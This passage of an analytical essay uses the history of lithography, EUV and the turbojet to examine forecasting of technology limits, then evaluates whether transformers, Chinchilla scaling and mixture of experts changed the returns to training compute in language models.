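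The assumption about lens size was based on the machines then on sale. Between 1974 and 1980 the leading aligners used mirrors to scan the image across the wafer, and the NA of such a system is very difficult to raise above 0.167. Aligners with glass lenses, which can have a larger NA, appeared in 1978. Experts regarded lens-making as a mature science with little room for improvement. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs in lens design.

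The assumption about depth of focus came from the customers. Depth of focus is the distance above and below the wafer's surface over which the image stays sharp, and the formula for it is

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / NA²

Because NA is squared in the formula for depth of focus, a larger lens shrinks the depth of focus faster than it shrinks the features. In the early 1980s chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k1 at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of 0.5 / NA, so a ratio of 3 caps NA at 0.167. An argument about mirrors had produced the same cap, and this agreement may have made the cap look firmer than it was. But as aligners neared the supposed limit, chipmakers put more work into controlling focus, and by 1994 the leading ones were managing with a ratio of about 1, which allows an NA of 0.5.

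The process constant, k1, fell as chipmakers got better resists and tighter control of production. By 1994 it was about 0.8 in factories and as low as 0.5 in research settings.

The table below applies the Rayleigh formula to these changes one at a time. The last row uses figures for the best machines of 2010 from Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*.

| Case | Wavelength (micrometres) | NA | k1 | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
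|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 1977 | 0.240 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lens, shallower focus | 0.240 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and control as well | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Best machines of 2010 | 0.193 | 1.35 | 0.27 | 0.039 |

The smallest feature in 2010 was about 37 times smaller than the predicted limit. The experts had treated the wavelength as the only practical thing to improve, but it accounts for a factor of just 1.2. The lens and the process constant account for the remaining factor of 30.

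X-ray and electron-beam machines had to compete with optical machines that kept improving. The first X-ray aligners aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, which would have been enough to displace optical machines in the early 1980s. By 1994, they would have had to reach about 0.1 micrometres. X-rays pass through an ordinary mask, so they need masks made of a different material. These masks must also be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas an optical mask is typically five times larger. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. In a talk reported by SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, the lithography veteran William Siegle called it the big blind alley and said that it rested mostly on a false assumption that optical methods would stop at 0.25 micrometres. Electron beams could draw fine lines but only slowly, and they ended up being used to make masks.

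Henderson's article records another failed forecast. In 1994 industry experts put the limit of optical lithography at around 0.2 micrometres. At the industry's rate of progress, this implied that optical machines would be replaced at the leading edge within three or four years, but they stayed there for more than twenty.

Some later forecasts were more careful. Rothschild quotes an expert who wrote in early 2002 that 45-nanometre chips would need a successor to optical lithography unless an invention significantly changed how people practised it. Chipmakers made such a change by filling the gap between lens and wafer with water, which allows a numerical aperture above 1. Engineers had considered this impractical a few years earlier. The expert's statement was true, but using it to predict when a successor would arrive also required estimating the chance of such an invention.

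The formula also contained a real limit, because k1 can't go below 0.25 with a single exposure. Chipmakers got round this by dividing a dense pattern between two or more rounds of processing, a technique called double or multiple patterning. The limit still applied to each exposure, but the finished chip could have a denser pattern than a single exposure allowed.

### The late arrival of extreme ultraviolet lithography

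The eventual successor was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the deep ultraviolet light used before it. Because glass and air both absorb EUV light, the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 drops of tin a second.

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) begins in 1981, when American researchers started to study imaging with soft X-rays. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, told a conference that he had formed an image by bending X-rays, and the audience seemed not to believe him. That year AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed a similar idea to the US government, and a reviewer replied that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres.

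By the mid-1990s the semiconductor industry was coordinating its research with a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. According to this roadmap, a new kind of lithography had to be ready for volume production by 2005 if chips were to keep pace with Moore's law. In 1997 an industry task force ranked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography as the fourth most likely candidate, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. Intel nevertheless formed a consortium that aimed to have a factory-ready EUV machine in 2004.

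In February 2003, Intel planned to start pilot production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography at the 45-nanometre generation in 2007 or 2008 and mass production at the 32-nanometre generation in 2009, according to Halfhill's *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (2003). Halfhill warned that optical lithography might last longer than anyone expected and delay the switch to EUV. IBM, a member of the same consortium, refused to commit to a date.

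Chipmakers began selling 45-nanometre chips in late 2007, all printed with deep ultraviolet light. Samsung (2018) announced in October 2018 that it had started wafer production with EUV, and TSMC (2019) dates its own volume production from the second quarter of 2019. Intel had expected to be the first to do so. The first electronic products containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019. EUV thus arrived about ten years later than Intel had planned, 11 years after the generation it was first meant for, and about 14 years after the date in the roadmap.

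A SemiWiki blogger pointed out that the predicted date for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography slipped by two years between 2003 and 2005, so the industry had made no progress towards it. A forecaster could have used that slippage to discount the predicted date. A date that recedes by a year every year provides very little information about when the technology will arrive, though it may still arrive.

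Pessimists about EUV were also wrong, since it did reach mass production. VerWey reports that a keynote speaker predicted in 2005 that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with it. The SemiWiki blogger declared that it was "not happening". Flagello, in *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, listed EUV among the technologies that had failed to dominate production despite claims of technical superiority. He worked for Nikon, which had given up its own EUV programme in 2011. All of them could point to a decade or more of broken promises.

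The delay was partly technical, since engineers struggled for years to make a bright enough light source and masks without defects, and partly economic. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a Bell Laboratories paper, explained that earlier challengers failed because it had always been cheaper to push the existing technology a little further than to replace it. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV or 34 with deep ultraviolet light. Chipmakers could tolerate the extra steps as long as the older machines were cheap and reliable.

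EUV's arrival made no visible break in the trend. TSMC introduced it in a variant of a 7-nanometre process that had already been in volume production for more than a year without it. Van Gerven notes in *TSMC's first EUV process reaches high-volume status* that EUV handled only a few critical layers of the chip. The industry had been expecting this new working principle for two decades, but someone watching for a jump in performance would have missed its arrival.

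### The turbojet and presumptive anomaly

In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant described a forecast of a technology's limit that held up. He used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where science indicates that the conventional method will fail under conditions it has not yet met, or that a radically different method would do much better. Engineers act on this while the conventional method is still working well. Constant's main example is the piston engine driving a propeller.

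A propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it also spins, so the speed of its tip through the air is

tip speed = √(forward speed² + rotational speed²)

The tips of a propeller 3 metres across, turning 1,500 times a minute, have a rotational speed of about 236 metres a second. On an aircraft flying at 180 metres a second (about 400 miles per hour), they move through the air at 296 metres a second, 87% of the speed of sound near the ground. They reach the speed of sound when the aircraft flies at about 245 metres a second (550 miles per hour). As the tips approach the speed of sound, lift on the blades falls sharply and drag rises steeply, wasting engine power.

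Real aircraft were approaching this region by 1931. That September, the Supermarine S6.B, a British racing plane, set a world speed record of 401.5 miles per hour, according to HistoryNet, a history magazine's website. The aerodynamicist John Stack noted that the air moving over its propeller was already near the speed of sound. During the Second World War, according to Time, the designers of the B-29 bomber geared its 16-foot propellers down to a third of the engine's speed to avoid problems at the tips.

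Engineers disagreed about the limit at the time. The early American research note *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound* disputed what it described as a general belief among aeronautical engineers that a physical limit existed at about the speed of sound. Some who accepted the limit did not accept the jet engine as the remedy. In 1929 Arnold Griffith, a senior scientist at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, advised the Air Ministry that Frank Whittle's idea for a jet engine was not worth further attention, according to the engineering institution IMechE. An early calculation also suggested that at an ordinary speed of 250 miles per hour, a jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same thrust power, although the gap narrowed as speed rose.

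Whittle took out patents in 1930, and the first jet-powered aircraft flew in Germany on 27 August 1939 with an engine by Hans von Ohain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review*. The two inventors worked separately, and Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* reports that both saw that fast flight required a replacement for the propeller. Meanwhile, the power of piston engines rose from under 350 horsepower in 1925 to over 3,500 in 1945. A forecaster waiting for engine power to level off would have had no reason to look for a successor when Whittle did.

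The forecast correctly identified what would fail and roughly at what speed, but it gave no calendar date. Whittle needed a compressor that raised air pressure fourfold, when existing ones managed 2.5, and combustion ten times as intense as in the best boilers. Nobody could have said in 1930 how long that would take. Meher-Homji thinks official opposition delayed the engine by years, and war surely sped up its later development. Judging by this case, physics can help identify a successor but is much less help in predicting when it will arrive.

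### Why the propeller's limit held

The lithography experts in 1977 and the jet pioneers both reasoned from sound physics, in which performance depended on several quantities at once. They differed in which quantities they treated as fixed. The lithography experts held constant the lens, the focus tolerance and the process, which other companies had every reason to improve. The propeller was limited by forward speed, which the designers wanted to increase. Gearing the propeller down helps somewhat, but a slower propeller needs longer blades or more of them to absorb the same power, and even a propeller that barely turned would reach the speed of sound when the aircraft did.

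How soon a successor arrived also depended on what it had to beat. Jets could fly at speeds where propellers wasted most of their power, so improvements to slower aircraft did not remove the reason to build jets. Propellers survived for a long time in other uses, and they still drove most airliners in the mid-1950s. EUV offered chipmakers a shorter process for printing features they could already print with a longer one, so each refinement of the optical method reduced the value of EUV.

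A forecaster can apply this to a claimed limit by listing every quantity in the calculation and asking who could change it and who would profit from doing so. If a number describes current practice, somebody will probably change it. The method is imperfect, because the experts of 1977 could have done the exercise and might still have judged lenses to be mature. The jet engine example also benefits from hindsight. If Whittle and von Ohain had failed to build a working compressor, historians might now cite the speed-of-sound limit as one more false alarm.

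Old technologies often improve most when a rival threatens them. Henderson cites research by Utterback and Kim on home iceboxes, which got much better once electric refrigerators appeared, and on steam locomotives, which improved after diesel-electric locomotives were introduced. Gas lighting improved so much that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company. These improvements were presumably possible before the threat, but nobody had enough reason to make them. So a forecast that compares a successor's expected performance with the incumbent's present performance will tend to predict the successor's takeover too early.

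Christensen's work on disk drives, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), supports the same conclusion for product components. According to Henderson, components often made dramatic improvements that nobody had predicted, and Christensen concluded that the technology was too complex to forecast accurately. Firms could not determine a component's limit from its S-curve. Their predictions could also be self-fulfilling, so the point where one firm's progress stopped was poor evidence of the technology's limit.

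### When nobody pays for a successor

Airspeed is a case where the trend ended. The record rose from 401.5 miles per hour in 1931 to 2,193 in 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance jet set a mark that no crewed jet has officially beaten. That is growth of about 3.8% a year, or a doubling every 18 years. If that rate had continued, the record in 2026 would be over 14,000 miles per hour. The calculation uses just two points, so it shows only the scale of the shortfall.

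Jets seem to have stopped getting faster because nobody wanted to pay for a faster one, rather than because physics ruled it out. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, had reached about 4,520 miles per hour in 1967. But satellites could take many of the photographs that the SR-71 took, missiles could deliver weapons faster than any crewed plane, and airlines found that passengers would not cover the cost of much higher speeds. This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe whether an unfunded jet would have worked, and a faster air-breathing engine might have run into serious technical trouble.

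The companies that would use EUV machines kept funding their development. Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the American national laboratories in 1997. In 2012, when ASML was short of cash, Intel put in another $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC each put in $1 billion, in exchange for ASML shares and further development. These companies had a clear estimate of what continued progress was worth to them.

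Forecasters can observe funding years ahead, unlike a breakthrough, but a successor's funding depends on the incumbent technology. VerWey finds that the successful extension of deep ultraviolet lithography in the early 2000s made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) programme less urgent. *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reported that chipmakers had again put off an important decision on EUV, this time by six to nine months, while they prepared to use multiple patterning instead. Good refinements of the old method reduce demand for its successor, so the successor can arrive late even when its own engineers are keeping to their plan.

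The pattern seems to be continuing with the next version of EUV, a refinement that uses larger mirrors to raise NA but keeps the same principle. The chip industry's current roadmap, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), expected the machines in the early 2020s, in time for the 2025 chip generation. According to AnySilicon's *ASML Expects First High-NA EUV Chips Within Months* (2026), in May 2026 ASML still expected the first chips made with the machines within months, while TSMC was holding back because the machines cost up to about $400 million each.

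### Smooth totals and late successors

A serious objection to emphasizing these delays is that the date of a particular successor may not matter, because the overall trend carries on without it. Moore's law continued through the years when EUV was late.

Intel's 2003 plan scheduled the 45-nanometre generation for 2007, and Intel was selling those chips by the end of that year, but the plan's date for EUV was wrong by ten years. The roadmap that Rothschild reported in 2010 projected a half-pitch (half the distance between the closest repeating lines) of 23 nanometres in 2016 and 16 in 2019. IEEE gives a half-pitch for the wiring of logic chips, which do the calculating, of 18 nanometres in 2018 and 15 in 2020. These figures are within about a year of the earlier trend, in a decade when the lithography needed to meet it was still in doubt. Rothschild also guessed that optical lithography might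 dominate for at least another ten years, which was about right.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this sort of regularity to forecast the next computing technology. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that the computing power a given sum could buy had grown exponentially for a century, through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, with a new technology taking over whenever the old one reached its limits. He therefore expected a sixth technology, three-dimensional molecular computing, to take over when flat chips reached their limit around 2020.

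Kurzweil was right that stacking would matter but wrong about the mechanism. Makers of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, had already stopped shrinking their circuits and begun to stack them. ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* mentions memory chips with 176 layers. Manufacturers still print these silicon chips with lithography, so they are not molecular computing. Logic chips, which do the computing in Kurzweil's sense, did not make the change. In 2020 IEEE expected them to switch to three-dimensional scaling in 2031. If that date holds, Kurzweil's forecast was at least a decade early for logic chips.

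Kurzweil inferred too much from the smooth overall growth in computing. A century of steady growth is evidence that growth will continue, but we can't tell from it whether a new paradigm or more refinements will be responsible. Around 2020 it was mostly refinements, together with EUV lithography, which prints flat patterns on silicon as earlier methods did.

The trend was smooth partly because the roadmap was a plan as well as a forecast, which limits how far one can rely on that smoothness. Chipmakers, toolmakers and laboratories all used the roadmap to decide what to work on, so they were working towards the trend they were predicting. Few industries have such an arrangement. Airspeed also rose steeply for a long time, but it stopped rising when its sponsors lost interest.

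Keeping to the trend also became far more expensive, which a chart of feature sizes doesn't show. An aligner cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s, two to three million in 1994 and over $40 million in 2010. ASML's first preproduction EUV machine, also in 2010, cost $120 million, although the makers had quoted $15 million to $20 million in 2001. By 2023 an EUV machine reportedly cost $350 million.

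A trend in one measure can also continue after it stops bringing the benefits people wanted from it. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* observes that since the 90-nanometre generation, shrinking a chip's features has not necessarily made it faster or reduced its power use, and that the price per transistor no longer falls as quickly as it did. Half-pitch kept shrinking on schedule, but its link to performance weakened. IEEE expects half-pitch to stop shrinking at 8 nanometres in 2028.

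The objection is therefore right for a forecaster who needs only the total over the next several years and has good reason to expect funding to continue. It does not help anyone who has to back a particular successor. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography and dropped it in 2001, and Nikon backed electron projection and dropped it in 2005. Moore's law held throughout, but the two companies, which had led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, lost most of the market to ASML.

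### How representative are these cases?

These cases became famous for their outcomes. Henderson studied optical lithography because it lasted unexpectedly long, and Constant studied the turbojet because it transformed aviation. Historians have less to explain when a successor arrives roughly when expected and does roughly what people expected, so these cases probably exaggerate both the long delays and the dramatic replacements. They can't be used to estimate what share of successors arrive on time.

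Counting every candidate within a single industry gives slightly better evidence. Of the four technologies that the 1997 task force ranked, three never reached mass production as a replacement for optical lithography, and the one that did was ranked last. Ordinary optical lithography did better with shorter wavelengths, moving from 365 to 248 to 193 nanometres without great trouble, mostly in the 1990s. The industry then spent several years on 157 nanometres, the obvious next step, but abandoned it because of problems with the lens material and other materials.

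By that count, two of three steps along the existing path succeeded, compared with one of four new principles, and the successful new principle took more than twenty years to get from the task force's ranking to volume production. The sample is tiny and comes from an industry with exceptional resources and planning, so these success rates are a poor guide to the next AI paradigm. They agree only broadly with the larger study by Sood and colleagues, whose Step And Wait model also did worst on technologies that were about to change dramatically.

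## Did transformers and mixture of experts change what more compute buys?

Language-model researchers can compare a new architecture with an old one early, so they can test directly whether it changes the returns to compute. Chipmakers, by contrast, had to guess how X-ray or extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would compare with optical ones years before anyone could run them side by side.

### A test for changed returns

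Researchers usually judge a language model in training by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, the irreducible loss. Scaling laws work best for the excess loss above that floor. Suppose the excess loss is

old method: a × C^(−α)
new method: b × C^(−β)

where C is training compute, α and β are the scaling exponents, and a and b are constants. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations of training. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with a smaller amount, C′, such that

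b × C′^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the exponent on C is zero, so the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and the new method eventually falls behind.

For example, if α is 0.10 and β is 0.125, the power is 1 − 0.10/0.125 = 0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.2, or about 4. A method equivalent to doubling the compute at a small laboratory would be equivalent to multiplying it by about 8 at a laboratory with a thousand times as much compute. The constants a and b set the starting gain but don't affect this growth.

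C in this formula is the old method's compute. A forecaster more often knows the budget for the new method, because that is what laboratories will run. In terms of C′ the gain is

gain = (a/b)^(1/α) × C′^(β/α − 1)

and a thousandfold increase in C′ multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.25, or about 5.6. Both versions describe the same two lines, but published gains "at" some level of compute can differ a lot depending on which method gets that compute.

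### From the LSTM to the transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) apply this test most directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They trained three kinds of model on the same collection of web text: an LSTM, a "modern" transformer, and a "retro" transformer without four improvements made since 2017. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million, while DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion.

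For each kind of model, the researchers tried eight learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) at each of 11 model sizes and used the results to set the rate for the main runs. They then took the lowest loss at each compute budget of at least 10^16 FLOPs, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a line.

| Method | Scaling exponent | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
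| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The transformer's loss clearly falls faster with added compute than the LSTM's. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. At the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gain was about 77-fold.

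Only the 7.9 figure seems to lie wholly within the range they tested. On the fitted line, an LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOPs to reach an excess loss of 2.5, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10^17, by the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token. The figure of 29 therefore already depends on extending the LSTM's line to about eight times the compute of that run.

The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the improvements between them don't depend on scale. The improvements were also small. Measured one at a time on a small transformer, a newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44, and moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer gave 1.87. Multiplying the individual estimates predicts a combined gain of 3.55.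 The fitted lines gave 1.33, although a comparison of individual training curves gave 2.7.

The researchers explain the shortfall by comparison with a car. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping out one part at a time exaggerates how much each contributed. The gains from real refinements seem to overlap in this way, which weakens the calculation that ten refinements of 1.3 each multiply to almost 14.

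A larger test also found modest gains from transformer recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's published model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with that year's best-known public text collection. They measured performance with fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of better recipes were worth 3.7 times the compute, and better data was worth 12 times.

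### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

Some gains depend on scale even though the architecture stays the same. The compute C used to train a transformer is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so developers with a bigger budget must decide how to divide it between the two. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a result known as "Chinchilla scaling" after the model they trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result to very small models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

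Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction was worth. They took Hoffmann's fitted formula as the truth:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With the best division of compute, the excess loss falls as a clean power law with an exponent of about 0.154. With Kaplan's division it becomes

28,738 / C^0.248 + 20.3 / C^0.076

which is a sum of two power laws. The term with the 0.248 exponent comes from the size of the model and shrinks quickly. The other comes from the amount of data and shrinks slowly, because Kaplan's recipe gives a growing model too little to read. The table applies their formula for the gain at several budgets.

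| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

As compute increases, the gain first shrinks to nothing and then grows. The change depends on scale, but it is not a simple shift from one exponent to another, because no single exponent describes the old recipe over this range. The data term dominates only from about 10^23 FLOPs. The old recipe then behaves like a power law with an exponent of 0.076, and the general formula gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.076/0.154), or about C^0.51.

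The two recipes agree at around 10^19 FLOPs, so a comparison at that scale would have given no reason to prefer either. The mistake wasted much compute only when budgets grew. The correction is also hard to classify, because it greatly increased the returns on compute but added nothing to the transformer's design, which already made those returns possible.

The calculation assumes that developers really followed Kaplan's recipe before 2022. Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear what many of them did.

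### Counting the gains since 2012

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the gains at the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's recipe gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, including 2 from mixture of experts. The total gain was about 3,360-fold.

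Because gains multiply, the researchers used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88%, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone accounts for 72%. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, which is 6.5 times more than the researchers' total.

The 88% is a share of the gains that the researchers reconstructed, which exclude those from better data and better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens). Adding their rough figures for these, at most 3 for data and 1.68 for tokenizers, would reduce the share to about 74%.

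The published exponents roughly reproduce the transformer figure. If a retro transformer gets 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much to match it, close to the product of 352 and 3.7, which is about 1,300. But if the LSTM gets 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the transformer needs only about 1/230 as much to match it. Both ratios are correct readings of the same lines, though they differ by a factor of six.

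Which old method is used as the reference matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the gain over transformers without experts is a constant factor of 2, with no growth.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise, gives an example of how standard measurements of algorithmic progress can mislead. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only their compute budget, and that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets. A standard measurement would show tenfold algorithmic progress over those years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

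This matters for extrapolating software progress over time. If most of the measured trend comes from one steep line, it should slow when compute growth slows, even if researchers keep inventing at the same rate. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used an earlier version of the same results to estimate that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path of compute, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs.

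### How far the transformer result can be trusted

The fit is very tight, but the researchers extrapolated it across five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs of about 10^17 FLOPs to budgets of 10^22. To test the result, they made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. With the lines held in place at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. With the constants fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million times. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total gain in every variant. So the steeper slope is much better supported than any particular multiplier at the frontier.

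Epoch AI made the same complaint about the first version of the paper, whose lines implied a gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOPs. The revised total of 3,360 is for less compute, so the two figures don't directly conflict. Still, the gains at small scale barely changed in the revision.

The LSTM results are the less reliable part of this comparison. Gundlach and colleagues had reasons to use a single layer, though it looks like a weak baseline for a modern transformer. Earlier work had found one layer competitive at about 10 million parameters, and in their own runs a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. But they note that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers, and that they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. The same effort on LSTMs might produce a better recipe and a steeper slope.

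The setup may also have held back both models. The LSTM learned from errors over only 32 tokens at a time, which would make longer dependencies hard to learn. The transformer saw passages of only 128 tokens, though much of its advantage presumably lies in longer ones.

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether architecture changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues report that Joel Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little change across architectures or optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters). In much of the theory, the exponent is a property of the data. However, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

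Comparing exponents from separate papers can't settle this. Published exponents for transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the text and the tokenizer. That range is more than twice as wide as the 0.026 gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer. We can learn much about architecture only from comparisons that use the same data and tuning effort, and very few of these exist for LSTMs and transformers on text.

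The transformer probably changed the returns to compute. The matched evidence on text and the study of speech both support this, and the gap between the transformer and the LSTM is large enough to allow for a fair amount of error. Better tuning of the LSTM could shrink the gap considerably, but it would have to raise the LSTM's exponent by almost 40% to close it.

### Mixture of experts: a multiplier or a steeper line?

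Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts, because routing tokens between experts is hard to get right in tiny models. Instead, they took a constant gain of 2 from the literature. Some of the studies they consulted found a smaller gain, and one found a larger gain but did not match the compute.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, in which every token uses every parameter. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Holding the compute per token fixed, they varied the number of experts from 2 to 256, so that with more experts each token used a smaller share of the parameters. Loss fell steadily as that share fell, at every compute budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs.

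They also found that the gain grew with the budget. Their formula predicts a gain of over 7 at 10^22 FLOPs for a model whose tokens each use about 3% of the experts. To check this, they trained a pilot model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token used 0.85 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the pilot scored slightly higher on average across benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0. This supports a gain of about 7 at that scale, but a comparison at one scale can't show that the gain grows with the budget.

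An early study by Aidan Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded instead that the advantage of mixture of experts fades beyond a certain model size. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the study's fixed training set. Mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens than dense models, so a fixed amount of text leaves them undertrained. In Tian and colleagues' pilot, the dense model learned faster at first, and the sparse one caught up late in training.

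Estimates of the gain still differ widely. Forethought cites another study that found a gain of 20 at only 10^20 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues attribute part of such differences to that study's sparser base model and its use of the same training settings at every scale. Released models also provide some evidence. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run, while Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on faster chips. This comparison is poorly controlled because DeepSeek made several other improvements at the same time.

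Whether the gain counts as a change in returns depends on how fast it grows with compute. In Tian and colleagues' fitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain for their recommended design by about a quarter. The compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.1 times a year, which adds roughly 15% a year to the initial gain. They fitted total loss without an irreducible floor, so their exponents aren't comparable with those for the LSTM. Leaving out the floor should, if anything, make the better method's line look flatter, so it doesn't obviously explain the growth they found.

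*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives bounds on the error of these models, which suggest that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law. The exponents match those of dense networks if one counts only the parameters that each token uses. But these are worst-case bounds, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki allows that experts which specialise could do better in practice.

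The newest scaling-law studies mostly compare mixture-of-experts models with each other. In *SMELT* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations tested models that pass each token through the middle half of their layers twice. They matched these looped models to ordinary ones on compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed to run them. They did 32 training runs, on models with up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each design.

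The looped design had an exponent of 0.250, compared with 0.237 for the ordinary one. It saved 6.8% to 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 14.7% to 18% at 10^21. The researchers' extrapolated savings reached about 20% at 10^22, but for two of their three sparsity levels the uncertainty range extended down to zero.

The formula assumes that sparsity changes only the constant, so it can't show whether experts themselves steepen the line. The fit leaves out the control models, in which every token used every expert, because including them made it worse for the sparse models. That may hint that dense and sparse models differ by more than a constant factor, though a poor fit has many possible causes.

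The table below compares these changes on one scale. In the rows with exponents, the values in the last column come from the formula for the new method's compute.

| Change | Old exponent | New exponent | Growth in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | 0.067 | 0.093 | × 2.4 |
| Dense to mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | not comparable | not comparable | × 1.3 |
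| Ordinary to looped mixture of experts | 0.237 | 0.250 | × 1.1 |
| Retro to modern transformer | 0.089 | 0.093 | × 1.1 |

The two bottom rows show a problem with treating the test as a yes-or-no question. Gundlach and colleagues read a difference of about 4% between exponents as no real difference, while the SMELT researchers present a 5.5% difference as a steeper frontier. Both readings are defensible, since the SMELT team designed its study to detect small effects. The last column is more useful to a forecaster than either label. The looped design's measured savings grew a little more slowly than its exponents imply, because the two fits have slightly different floors.

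By this measure, mixture of experts looks like a large one-off gain plus a modest steepening in the returns to compute. Its effect is in the same direction as the transformer's but much smaller, and a forecaster who treated it as a fixed multiplier of about 7 would be roughly right over a year or two.

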